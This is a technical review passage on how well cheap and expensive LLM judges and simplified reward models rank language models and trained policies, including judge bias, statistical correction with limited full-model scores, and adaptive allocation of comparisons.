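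Part of the speedup may come from larger updates rather than from using ranks. Choi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the random part of each update has a mean squared size 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) times that of GRPO, where G is the number of outputs per prompt. This ratio is 1.71 for the eight outputs they used. They acknowledge that the larger updates also move the policy away from its starting point faster. Since overoptimisation depends on that distance, it would be more informative to compare the two methods at equal distances than after equal numbers of steps.

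Some of Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that most of the useful information in a reward model's scores is in how they order the outputs. With five outputs per prompt, Kendall's tau between the proxy's and the reference's scores predicted the outcome as well as Pearson's r did, although only Pearson's r uses the size of the differences. A measure of whether score differences matched the probability of being right was almost unrelated to the outcome (Spearman correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO). The best-of-n result is expected, because the choice of the top output depends only on the order.

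In reinforcement learning theory, the gaps between scores matter more. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores. GRPO and the rank-based method both avoid much of this problem by rescaling the scores for each prompt, but the relative size of the gaps still matters. In the example with the mediocre output, lowering that output's score from 0.8 to 0.1 doesn't change the order of the outputs, but its logit then rises about 14 times as fast as the best output's, down from 26 times.

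Discarding the gaps between rewards can also train a policy in the wrong direction. Suppose a system can either give a cautious answer worth 0.6 or make a guess worth 0.7 when right and 0 when wrong. If 60% of its guesses are right, guessing is worth only 0.42 on average. Suppose ten outputs contain five cautious answers, three right guesses and two wrong ones. The right guesses rank in the top three places and the wrong ones in the bottom two. The equally spaced numbers then average +0.22 for the guesses and −0.22 for the cautious answers, so training encourages guessing. GRPO would encourage caution, because the wrong guesses are much further below the mean than the right ones are above it.

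## Rankings of language models by cheap and expensive judges

Teams that only want to compare finished systems, without training on the scores, usually prompt a general language model to judge them. The prices of these judges can differ by a factor of 30 or more. Most studies compare the judges' rankings with rankings from human votes. Very few compare a cheap judge's ranking with an expensive judge's, though the published figures sometimes allow that comparison.

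### From verdicts to a ranking

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) collected verdicts from judges in four formats. In three, the judge sees one response and scores it from 0 to 100, picks one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good", or answers yes or no to whether it is good, in which case the probability of "yes" becomes the score. In the fourth, the judge compares the response with one from a fixed reference system, an early version of GPT-4. Comparing every pair of the 63 systems on 500 prompts would take 976,500 comparisons, while comparing each system with the reference takes about 31,500. But a reference much weaker than the systems loses almost every time, so the comparisons barely distinguish the systems.

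The team then has to combine the verdicts. It can take each system's mean or median score, count how often the system beats the others, or fit Bradley–Terry abilities, which account for opponents' strength. Suppose system A wins 60% of its comparisons against an opponent with an ability of 1, and system B wins 75% against an opponent with an ability of 0. B has the higher win rate, but A ranks higher by estimated ability, at 1.41 to B's 1.10.

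*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges that compare pairs of responses prefer whichever comes first. This bias can be much stronger in cheap judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs in both orders and measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 for the less expensive Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the judge sees every pair in both orders and a changed verdict counts as a tie, the bias mostly just wastes verdicts, because it doesn't systematically help any one system in the ranking.

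### Many wrong verdicts, good rankings

Gera and colleagues tested 48 judges: ten language models in each of the four formats, and eight reward models. The judges scored about 32,000 responses from 63 systems, and the study compared their rankings of the systems with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's votes on hard English prompts. The voters and the judges saw different prompts and responses, though the prompts were of a similar kind. The table shows some of the best results, each with the format and the method of combining scores that worked best for that model.

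| Judge | Format | Kendall's tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | Five labels | 0.83 |
| URM, 8 billion | Reward model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Comparison with the reference system | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | Score from 0 to 100 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Score from 0 to 100 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Score from 0 to 100 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Probability of "yes" | 0.78 |

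The size of the judge made little difference. Assuming no ties, the largest Llama model misordered 9.5% of pairs and the smallest 11%. But these figures are for the best of 16 combinations of format and method for each model, and picking the best one requires the human ranking, which a team that relies on a judge usually doesn't have. The choice of format mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model.

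These figures also do not show whether the small Llama judge could replace the large one. The two could disagree on anywhere from 1.5% to 20.5% of pairs, so the tau between their rankings could be as high as 0.97 or as low as 0.59. Gera and colleagues warn that two judges can have the same correlation with the voters and still produce different rankings.

Judges rank systems well partly because some of them exaggerate the differences. When people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, the largest Llama judge usually did so more than 90% of the time. Judges that exaggerated more tended to produce better rankings (r = 0.55). Exaggeration makes small samples more reliable. A system with a 60% chance of winning each comparison fails to win a majority of 25 comparisons 15% of the time, but one with a 70% chance fails only 2% of the time. Gera and colleagues suggest that human votes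 may be less extreme because they come from many people with different tastes, or that judges may recognise strong systems by superficial cues.

Judges whose errors varied more between systems produced worse rankings (r = −0.56), as the earlier arithmetic on mean errors would predict. Most judges shared some errors. Most overrated Athene-70B, often placing it first, and the judges' median rank for an older version of GPT-4 was 38th, whereas the voters ranked it 27th.

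Accuracy on single pairs was not a reliable guide. Judges with higher scores on RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems.

### A preregistered test with nine systems

Han and Kim based a prediction on the optimistic finding and registered it before collecting the final verdicts. They expected judges to agree poorly with individual votes but rank systems well, with a median tau above 0.8. The judges and voters compared the same responses, unlike in *JuStRank*.

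Agreement on single comparisons was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a judge and the voters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If they agree on 70% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

They checked the judges' conclusions about pairs of systems as well as their rankings. The votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 of the 33 pairs with direct comparisons. A judge reaches a conclusion on a pair if its own verdicts also show a significant winner, and the conclusion is correct if it is the same winner the votes showed.

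| Judge | Kappa | Tau with the human ranking | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

The median tau was 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.72, so the prediction failed. It would have failed even without Luna, since the other four judges have a median of 0.78. Sonnet and Opus both matched the voters less well than the low-cost Haiku did. The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim excluded votes for a tie, so every tie a judge declared counts as a disagreement. The judges declared ties in 12% to 22% of comparisons.

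The nine systems probably differ less in quality than the 63 in *JuStRank*, which would lower tau for any judge. But Haiku and Flash-Lite reached 0.89 on these nine systems, so the narrow range can't be the whole explanation. Luna's result may not be typical of the model, because it ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning. Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or the setting caused its low agreement.

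Asking the same judge for more verdicts didn't solve the problem. On the 23 pairs where voters preferred the winner by at least 60% to 40%, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' winner from only 25 verdicts in all but one case. Identifying the winner reliably from the votes took samples of 50 or more on eight of those pairs. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to settle on the voters' winner for 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with up to 100 verdicts each.

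The study has few systems and one vote per comparison. Han and Kim simulated judges that err as often as the real ones but at random, and all five observed taus fell within the simulated range. The rankings alone therefore can't show that the errors favour particular systems, although the differences by provider can. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing the results for the three Anthropic models. They say they did so because they would have needed another hosting account, but the change weakens the preregistration. The votes date from 2025 and record preference, not accuracy.

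### Confirming a result with a second judge

A team without human votes may repeat an evaluation with a judge from another provider and trust only the conclusions both judges reach. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions were correct, compared with 90% of those shared by two judges.

Confirmation by a second judge didn't help Haiku, a good judge, though the average doesn't show this. Haiku alone reached 23 conclusions, 22 of them correct. Requiring Luna to confirm them left only eight, seven of them correct, so the check discarded 15 correct conclusions and kept the only wrong one. With Flash-Lite as the second judge, all 23 conclusions remained, including the wrong one. Confirmation would have helped a team that started with Luna, because Haiku removed six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions and none of its correct ones. But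 without votes, a team can't know whether its first judge is more like Haiku or Luna.

A second judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. All three low-cost judges disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons where each of them chose a winner, while independent errors would have produced only 3.5%. In some of these cases the voter probably made an unusual choice, which would make every competent judge look wrong. The results for the 23 pairs of systems support this explanation, because unusual votes average out there and the three judges share only one wrong conclusion.

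*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) found a similar pattern with twelve judges and 1,460 comparisons on the site that collects the Chatbot Arena votes. According to Han and Kim, the judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The analysis covers single comparisons and doesn't rank systems.

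A larger panel protects a team against an unlucky choice of judge. In *Decentralized Arena* (2025), many language models judged one another, and the resulting ranking had a 95% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. Han and Kim's majority vote of five judges ranked the systems better than three of those judges did individually, but worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

### Favouring a judge's own provider

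The 2023 study of MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena could not determine whether judges prefer their own answers, because it had too little data and the differences were small. Arena later reported that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. When Llama-3-70B was the only judge in *Decentralized Arena*, it ranked itself and a related fine-tuned model first and second. But Gera and colleagues found this favouritism only in some cases, and it was not consistent across verdict formats.

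A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the preference isn't necessarily a bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier tests confuse self-preference with other effects, and that removing one confounding factor could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reduced the preference itself by 31.5% on average with a structured evaluation along several dimensions.

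Han and Kim used the differences between judge and voter scores described earlier to calculate how much more each judge favours its own provider's systems than other providers' systems. The results were +0.19 for Flash-Lite, +0.17 for Opus, +0.13 for Sonnet, −0.04 for Luna and −0.14 for Haiku.

Flash-Lite's figure is the highest, but this may have little to do with Google being its provider. Flash-Lite exaggerates existing gaps, and Google's systems already ranked near the top. Haiku, which is not a Google model, raised Google's systems almost as much. Exaggeration can't explain why Opus and Sonnet favoured Anthropic's systems, because the voters ranked those at the bottom. Self-preference might explain it, but Luna, which comes from OpenAI, favoured Anthropic's systems more than twice as strongly as Opus did. Opus, Sonnet and Luna may all reward something in those responses that the voters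 did not.

Sonnet looks like a closer substitute for Opus than Haiku does, because its differences from the voters are within 0.03 of Opus's for every provider. But Sonnet would save less, since Norman and colleagues list April 2026 prices per million input tokens of $5 for Opus 4.6, $3 for Sonnet 4.6 and $1 for Haiku 4.5.

### Exam questions, creative work and close systems

Judging is easier when answers are clearly right or wrong. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by their answers to university exam questions in Chinese. GPT-4o grades each answer from 0 to 3, mainly for correctness, and its grades agree with human experts' grades 90% of the time. Each system answers 1,000 questions, and 17 representative systems score between 78.8 and 93.7 out of 100.

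The scores span 15 points, so a different judge could reproduce the broad order, but some adjacent models are nearly tied. DeepSeek-V3 scores 90.36 and Qwen-3-235B scores 90.32, a difference of about one point out of the 3,000 available. A judge that gave Qwen two more points in total would reverse them. Zhang and colleagues report that the ranking hardly changes when they draw new questions, but GPT-4o graded every sample, so this result doesn't show whether the ranking would hold under a different judge.

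Expensive judges have a larger advantage when correctness is hard to assess. Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with the labels of two benchmarks, one pair of responses at a time. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, whose labels record people's preferences, and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, whose labels record whether an answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. GPT-5.4 mini trailed GPT-5.4 by 0.08 on MT-Bench and by 0.23 on JudgeBench. A team that validates a cheap judge on people's preferences may therefore trust it too much when using it to grade mathematics.

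Agreement was much lower in marketing. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 professionals made 11,012 comparisons between ideas from 16 language models. Three judges then compared the same pairs, and each judge used three prompts. Spearman's rho between a judge's ranking and the professionals' ranged from 0.04 to 0.63 across 27 results. According to the paper, it was typically at most 0.35, although 11 of the results were higher.

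Bhat and colleagues conclude that judges can't replace human evaluation in this field. However, the systems were so close that the human rankings are unreliable. Over all tasks, the professionals preferred the best system to the worst only about 61% of the time. Each of the 27 correlations uses the human ranking from just one of the three tasks. If the votes were evenly divided, each system took part in about 460 comparisons per task, which gives its Bradley–Terry score a standard error of about 0.09. Sixteen equally good systems would then typically show a gap of about 0.3 between the highest and lowest scores by chance, and the actual gap within a task was rarely larger. Even a judge that perfectly reproduced the professionals' true average preferences could therefore have had a low rho.

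Noise in the votes doesn't explain all the variation between judges, since they were all compared with the same votes. On the task that asked for unconventional campaign ideas, Claude Sonnet 4 had a rho of 0.60 to 0.63, depending on its prompt, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.27 to 0.34. On another task, changing the prompt raised GPT-4o's rho from 0.17 to 0.52. The judges often placed OpenAI's o3 near the top, whereas the professionals placed it near the middle.

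Developers usually need to compare systems of similar ability. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers establish the reliability of judges under conditions very different from their use in model development, and propose testing them on systems that are close in ability. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives a rough idea of how fine a distinction a judge can make. It compares four judges that score systems out of ten on retrieving scientific information from memory. Gemini gave higher scores than the other judges but produced essentially the same ranking. Rankings from a single judge were reliable when the gaps were large but unstable for near-ties, and the paper advises against claiming that one system is better than another when their scores are within one or two points.

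### Small judges measured against large ones

In *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether language models can produce complete lists of facts, judges of different sizes graded the same 9,045 answers, all from Claude Opus 4.6. The smallest judge, a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, gave scores very close to those of much larger judges, with a Spearman's rho of 0.972 and an average difference of 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that small judges produce nearly the same ranking of models as its default judge, which has 120 billion parameters, but this rho measures whether the judges order one model's answers alike. If the average difference were also at most 0.022 for every other model, the two judges would have to rank any two models in the same order when either judge's mean scores for them differed by more than 0.044.

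Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, had four Gemini models of different sizes and generations judge how relevant documents were to a query. They used the judgments to score 14 rankers, which are systems that put search results in order, so the rankings under different judges can be compared directly. A ranker's score is near 1 when the most relevant documents come first. Seven of the rankers use language models, and one is a conventional keyword search. The other six are artificial. One sorts the documents by human relevance labels, and five do the same but then swap some of the best documents with some of the worst.

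On the 2019 queries, the ideal ranker scored 0.89 under the human labels and the best language-model ranker scored 0.75. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments, they scored 0.86 and 0.95. Gemini placed all seven language-model rankers above all six artificial ones, whereas under the human labels the best four artificial rankers beat every language-model ranker. The tau between Gemini's ranking and the human ranking was only 0.08 over all 14 rankers, but 0.60 among the six artificial rankers alone.

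Balog and colleagues attribute the reversal to a bias in favour of rankers that use language models. Such a ranker and a language model judge both have to estimate how relevant a document is, and they plausibly do so in similar ways. The style of the text seems not to matter. When the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents, the ideal ranker's score under Gemini 1.5 Pro did not change significantly. The size of the bias is uncertain, because the ideal ranker follows the human labels exactly, including any mistakes in them, and any other assessor would probably find its order less than ideal.

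The cheaper judges' rankings are much closer to Gemini 1.5 Pro's ranking than to the human one. The table shows their taus with Pro's ranking, calculated from the published scores, and the published taus with the human ranking.

| Judge | Tau with 1.5 Pro, 2019 queries | Tau with 1.5 Pro, 2020 queries | Tau with humans, 2019 queries | Tau with humans, 2020 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
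| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1 Nano | 0.44 | 0.33 | −0.25 | 0.01 |

Flash reproduced Pro's ranking exactly on the 2020 queries. On the 2019 queries it reversed 4 of 91 pairs of rankers, and Pro's scores for the two rankers in each of those pairs differed by less than 0.02. Flash would be an excellent substitute for Pro, though neither judge's ranking is close to the human one. Part of the agreement between Flash and Pro comes from easy pairs, such as any ranker against the keyword search, which both judges place last. Among the seven language-model rankers, the tau between Flash and Pro falls to 0.71 on the 2019 queries but stays at 1 on the 2020 queries. Nano, the smallest judge, can't replace Pro. Its relevance labels agreed with the human ones no better than chance, and its scores for all 14 rankers on the 2019 queries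 lie between 0.58 and 0.63.

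## Correcting a ranking with a limited number of full-model scores

More scores from a biased judge make its ranking more precise but no more accurate. In Han and Kim's study, for example, some judges failed to settle on the voters' winner for many pairs. A team that can obtain some full-model scores can use them to measure and subtract the simplified model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives the general method, which combines a small set of trusted labels with a large set of machine predictions.

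### Measuring the error and subtracting it

The team does the following for each policy:

1. Score N + n outputs with the simplified model.
2. Choose n of those outputs at random and score them with the full model too.
3. Average the simplified scores of the other N outputs, then add the mean difference between the full and simplified scores of the n outputs.

With r for the full score and r′ for the simplified one, the estimate and its variance are

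Ĵ = (mean of r′ over N outputs) + (mean of r − r′ over n outputs)

Var(Ĵ) = Var(r′)/N + Var(r − r′)/n.

The mean of r′ has expected value J′ and the mean difference has expected value J − J′, so their sum has expected value J, however biased the simplified model is. Increasing N shrinks only the first variance term. Without the correction, more simplified scores would only bring the estimate closer to J′, which differs from J by the policy's mean error.

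Suppose the full model values policy A at 0.70 and policy B at 0.67, while the simplified model values them at 0.71 and 0.74. Collecting more simplified scores would still leave B ahead, because the simplified model overvalues B by 0.07 and A by only 0.01. Subtracting each policy's own mean error restores the order. Subtracting the same amount from both would not, because it would leave the gap between them unchanged.

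### How many double scores a close pair needs

If A and B answer the same prompts, the team can take the difference between their scores on each prompt, d under the full model and d′ under the simplified one. The corrected gap is the mean of d′ plus the mean of d − d′.

Suppose simplified scores are free and unlimited, so the team knows the mean of d′ exactly. The standard deviation across prompts is 0.40 for d and 0.25 for d − d′. For the 95% interval to extend no further than the gap of 0.03 on either side, the number of doubly scored prompts must be

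n = (1.96 × 0.25 / 0.03)² ≈ 267.

Using full scores alone, the team would need (1.96 × 0.40 / 0.03)² ≈ 683 prompts. Each prompt takes two full scores, one per policy, so the correction reduces the number of full scores needed by about 830.

With either sample size, the estimated gap has the right sign 97.5% of the time. But the interval excludes zero only about half the time, because the estimate falls below 0.03 as often as above it. Raising the chance of excluding zero to 80% takes about 545 prompts scored by both models, or 1,395 scored by the full model alone.

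The saving depends on the correlation ρ between d and d′. If both have the same variance, the variance of d − d′ is 2(1 − ρ) times that of d, so the correction increases the variance when ρ is below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting the weight given to the simplified scores. With the best weight and unlimited simplified scores, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times that of full scores alone. The table applies both formulas to the same gap of 0.03, for which full scores alone need 683 prompts.

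| Correlation between d and d′ | Doubly scored prompts, plain correction | Doubly scored prompts, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 68 | 67 |
| 0.80 | 273 | 246 |
| 0.50 | 683 | 512 |
| 0.30 | 956 | 621 |
| 0 | 1,366 | 683 |

Simplified scores also take some resources to produce, and having too few of them can cancel the reduction in full-model scoring. If d′ has a standard deviation of 0.40 and there are only 1,000 other prompts with simplified scores, the plain correction needs about 841 doubly scored prompts, which is worse than using full scores alone.

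Grading 1,019 runs costs about $100 with Opus and $3 with a cheap judge, at the prices in *OSReward*. Grading both agents on 683 tasks with Opus therefore costs about $134. The least expensive mix uses both judges on about 340 tasks and only the cheap judge on another 3,200, for a total of about $87. However, both agents then have to attempt nearly 2,900 more tasks, which could easily cost more than the $47 saved.

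### A limit on the saving

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that correction saves at most half of the reference labels when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. The paper's references are correct answers and expert votes, but the proof covers any pass/fail reference, including a full model's verdicts. The judge's accuracy is the share of outputs on which its verdict matches the reference's, and the system's accuracy is its pass rate under the reference. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the system's, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference's is at most 0.5. Correction then reduces the variance by at most half, no matter how many verdicts the judge supplies.

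Suppose a system passes 95% of the time and the judge's agreement is also 95%, so the judge makes as many mistakes as the system does. At best, the judge catches every failure and wrongly fails an equal number of good outputs. Then only half of the outputs it fails are real failures, and the squared correlation is 0.47.

The same judge is therefore less useful for stronger policies. If it agrees with the reference on 90% of passes and 90% of failures, correction can reduce the number of labels needed by up to 63% for a policy that passes 60% of the time, but by at most 25% for one that passes 95% of the time.

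Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking. A judge with 90% agreement can overrate one policy by 0.10 and underrate another by 0.10, so without further assumptions only a gap above 0.20 guarantees their order. A judge can even reverse the whole ranking of systems that are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly and grades systems by whether they give the same answers. System A is right on 90% of the questions and system B on 80%, and both are right whenever the judge is. A matches the judge on 80% of the questions and B on 90%, because B shares more of the judge's mistakes.

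The limit assumes that both the judge and the reference give pass/fail verdicts, and that the estimator is unbiased and doesn't model how the verdicts depend on the prompt. It also assumes that the labelled outputs are an independent random sample, not an adaptive one, which Dorner and colleagues state explicitly in a revised version of the paper. For judges that give graded scores, they prove a similar limit only for the prediction-powered estimator. The comparison of agreement with pass rate is most natural when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from a twofold to a fourfold reduction in labels.

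In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the possible reduction was nearly always less than twofold. The clear exception was when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

The limit may not apply when the simplified model is a close copy of the full one. For example, the 4-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model agreed with the original on 98.8% of pairs. If it agreed as often when comparing two evenly matched policies, and its disagreements favored each policy equally often, correction could reduce the number of full-model comparisons needed about twentyfold.

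The team still has to measure the error separately for each policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing systems is less reliable than scoring one, since a correction that works for one system may not work for another. Even an unbiased judge may save no work, because the team can't know it is unbiased without checking.

### Ranking without any reference scores

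A team with no full-model scores has to rely on assumptions about the simplified model. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) work out which assumptions are enough to rank policies when an LLM judge can score unlimited outputs. They describe a judge by its probability of giving each score to an output of each true quality level, and at first assume that these probabilities are the same for every policy.

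With two levels, this constancy is enough. If the judge passes a share p of good outputs and a share f of bad ones, a policy whose outputs are good with probability g gets a pass rate of

f + g(p − f).

If a judge passes good outputs more often than bad ones, and does so at the same rates for every policy, then a policy's pass rate rises with its share of good outputs. The judge therefore ranks the policies correctly even if nobody knows those rates. If a judge's rates differ only when it grades its own outputs, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four policies.

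With three levels, a judge whose error rates are the same for every policy can still rank the policies wrongly. Suppose the judge gives the scores 1, 2 and 3 to 50%, 10% and 40% of policy A's outputs, and to 40%, 40% and 20% of policy B's. If the judge is always right, A has the higher average, 1.9 to 1.8. But suppose it gives a 1 to half of the outputs that deserve a 2, and grades all others correctly. Then 20% of A's outputs and 80% of B's deserve a 2, and B has the higher true average, 2.2 to 2.0. Both explanations fit the judge's scores, so collecting more of them can't show which policy is better. Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any scale with three or more levels, and adding judges doesn't rule them out.

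The possible score distributions are points on a simplex, which is a line segment for two score levels and a triangle for three. The judge's unknown error rates are the corners of a smaller shape inside the simplex, and moving those corners can change the order of the policies.

This result supports the common advice to ask judges for pass/fail verdicts, but only when true quality also has two levels. When it has more than two, even perfect pass/fail verdicts can rank policies in the wrong order, as in the earlier examples.

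Vossler and colleagues varied their assumptions about judge quality on five benchmarks and checked whether the rankings changed. The rankings were stable on some benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions), but not on Omni-MATH (competition mathematics problems).

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, make a different assumption. All judges share one underlying ranking, but their verdicts depend on it to different degrees. If s is a system's score and γ is a judge's discrimination, then

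P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

When two systems' scores differ by 0.5, a judge with a γ of 2 prefers the better one 73% of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0.2 only 52% of the time. The method estimates the scores and the γs together from the judges' verdicts, so a nearly random judge has little influence. The verdicts alone can't determine the scale or direction of the scores, so Xu and colleagues require every γ to be positive and their product to be 1.

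In simulations, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which treats all judges alike, did worse with more data because its intervals shrank around biased estimates.

The data in these simulations came from the judge-aware model itself. Real judges can favour particular systems, and the model has no term for that. If most of the judges overrate a system for its formatting, the estimated ranking will overrate it too, and an accurate judge that disagrees may get a low γ. Xu and colleagues caution that γ measures how strongly a judge's verdicts follow the estimated ranking, not whether they are correct. Combining several cheap judges in this way gives their consensus, which may differ from the expensive judge's ranking.

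Past reference labels can help rank a new system that has none. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, use old human votes and judge verdicts to estimate each judge's sensitivity and its bias towards features such as length and formatting. They then estimate the new system's place in the human ranking from judge verdicts alone. More verdicts can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of old votes.

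### Spending full-model scores on close or leading policies

If a team can get a limited number of full-model scores, dividing them equally among policies wastes many on policies that are clearly not the best. Zouhar and colleagues instead choose the next policy to score with probability proportional to 1/rank in the current ranking. With ten policies, the top-ranked policy gets about 34% of the scores and the last policy about 3%.

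This rule follows from their version of weighted tau, which gives each policy a weight of 1/rank². They prove that sampling in proportion to the square root of the weight minimises the weighted uncertainty in the ranking if the errors in the policies' average scores are independent and normal and all scores are equally noisy. They acknowledge that real scores are not equally noisy.

They tested several rules by replaying 37 machine translation evaluations with about 15 systems each. The scores were human ratings, and the reference ranking used all of them. The table shows the average weighted tau with the test items in random order and with the easiest items first. The last column shows the easiest-first results with a correction for item difficulty, explained below.

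| Allocation | Random order | Easiest items first | Easiest first, difficulty corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| Proportional to 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| One step ahead, with all ratings known | 0.951 | 0.649 | 0.897 |

When items came in random order, sampling by rank did as well as a rule that picked the most useful rating with all of them known in advance. When the easiest items came first, sampling by rank did worse than equal allocation, because the leading systems got more scores and so moved on to harder items, which lowered their averages. Estimating each item's difficulty and filling in the missing scores removed much of this unfairness.

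Sampling by rank also keeps giving scores to a leader that is already far ahead. Zouhar and colleagues' alternative gives the next score to the policy where it would most increase certainty about the pairwise order, again with more weight on the top of the ranking. This accounts for the gaps between policies, but the result was almost the same, at 0.950 with random order.

Bias correction is still needed when comparisons are allocated adaptively. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested both methods with a Llama judge and measured the share of the true top systems that each found. Adaptive allocation alone raised this share only from 0.50 to 0.51, while bias correction alone raised it to 0.61. Using both raised it to 0.82, since focusing comparisons on the apparent leaders helps only if those systems are truly among the best.

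*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines adaptive allocation with prediction-powered correction. The paper reports that the true rank of the top system on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have been anywhere from 1 to 29, so the ranking needs to be much more precise.

Adaptive allocation samples some pairs of systems much more often than others, which can change a Bradley–Terry ranking even with unlimited data, as in the earlier example of circular preferences. To prevent this, Sargent and colleagues divide each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair. A vote on a pair chosen 5% of the time counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair chosen 50% of the time. They do the same for the correction to the judge's prediction and choose a separate weight for the judge on each pair.

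The method fails if any pair's chance of being chosen falls to zero. With an imperfect judge, some random sampling must provably continue, although a better judge reduces how much is needed. In synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

### Checks after further optimisation

When a team trains a policy on the simplified score, the correction it measured earlier may no longer apply. Suppose a policy has a simplified value of 0.72 and a full value of 0.70, so its correction is −0.02. Training raises the simplified value to 0.80, and the old correction gives an estimated full value of 0.78. But if the correction for the trained policy is −0.12, its full value is 0.68, and training has made it worse. The team therefore needs to score a new random sample of the trained policy's outputs with both models.

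Training may also have increased the number of double scores needed, because it tends to push the simplified scores towards the top of their range, where they vary less and predict the full scores less well. Suppose the two models' scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.80 before training. If training halves the spread of the simplified scores, and the part of the full scores that they can't predict varies as much as before, the correlation drops to about 0.55. The largest possible saving then falls from 64% of the full scores to 31%. With pass/fail verdicts, a rising pass rate can also bring the policy under Dorner and colleagues' limit.

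A team that assumes the judge's error rates are the same for the old and new policies should check them separately for each. This takes more outputs than estimating the pass rate. A policy that fails 5% of the time produces only about 15 failures in 300 outputs, too few to estimate accurately how often the judge catches them.

Methods that learn a judge's biases from past outputs also require the new outputs to resemble the old ones. Zhou and colleagues assume that the judge's sensitivity and biases stay the same, and that the past comparisons cover the features of the new ones. If training has doubled the length of the answers, the past data may contain no answers of similar length from which to estimate the judge's bias.

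As long as the prompts and both scoring models stay the same, the team can reuse the corrections for unchanged policies and needs new full-model scores only for the policies it has retrained.
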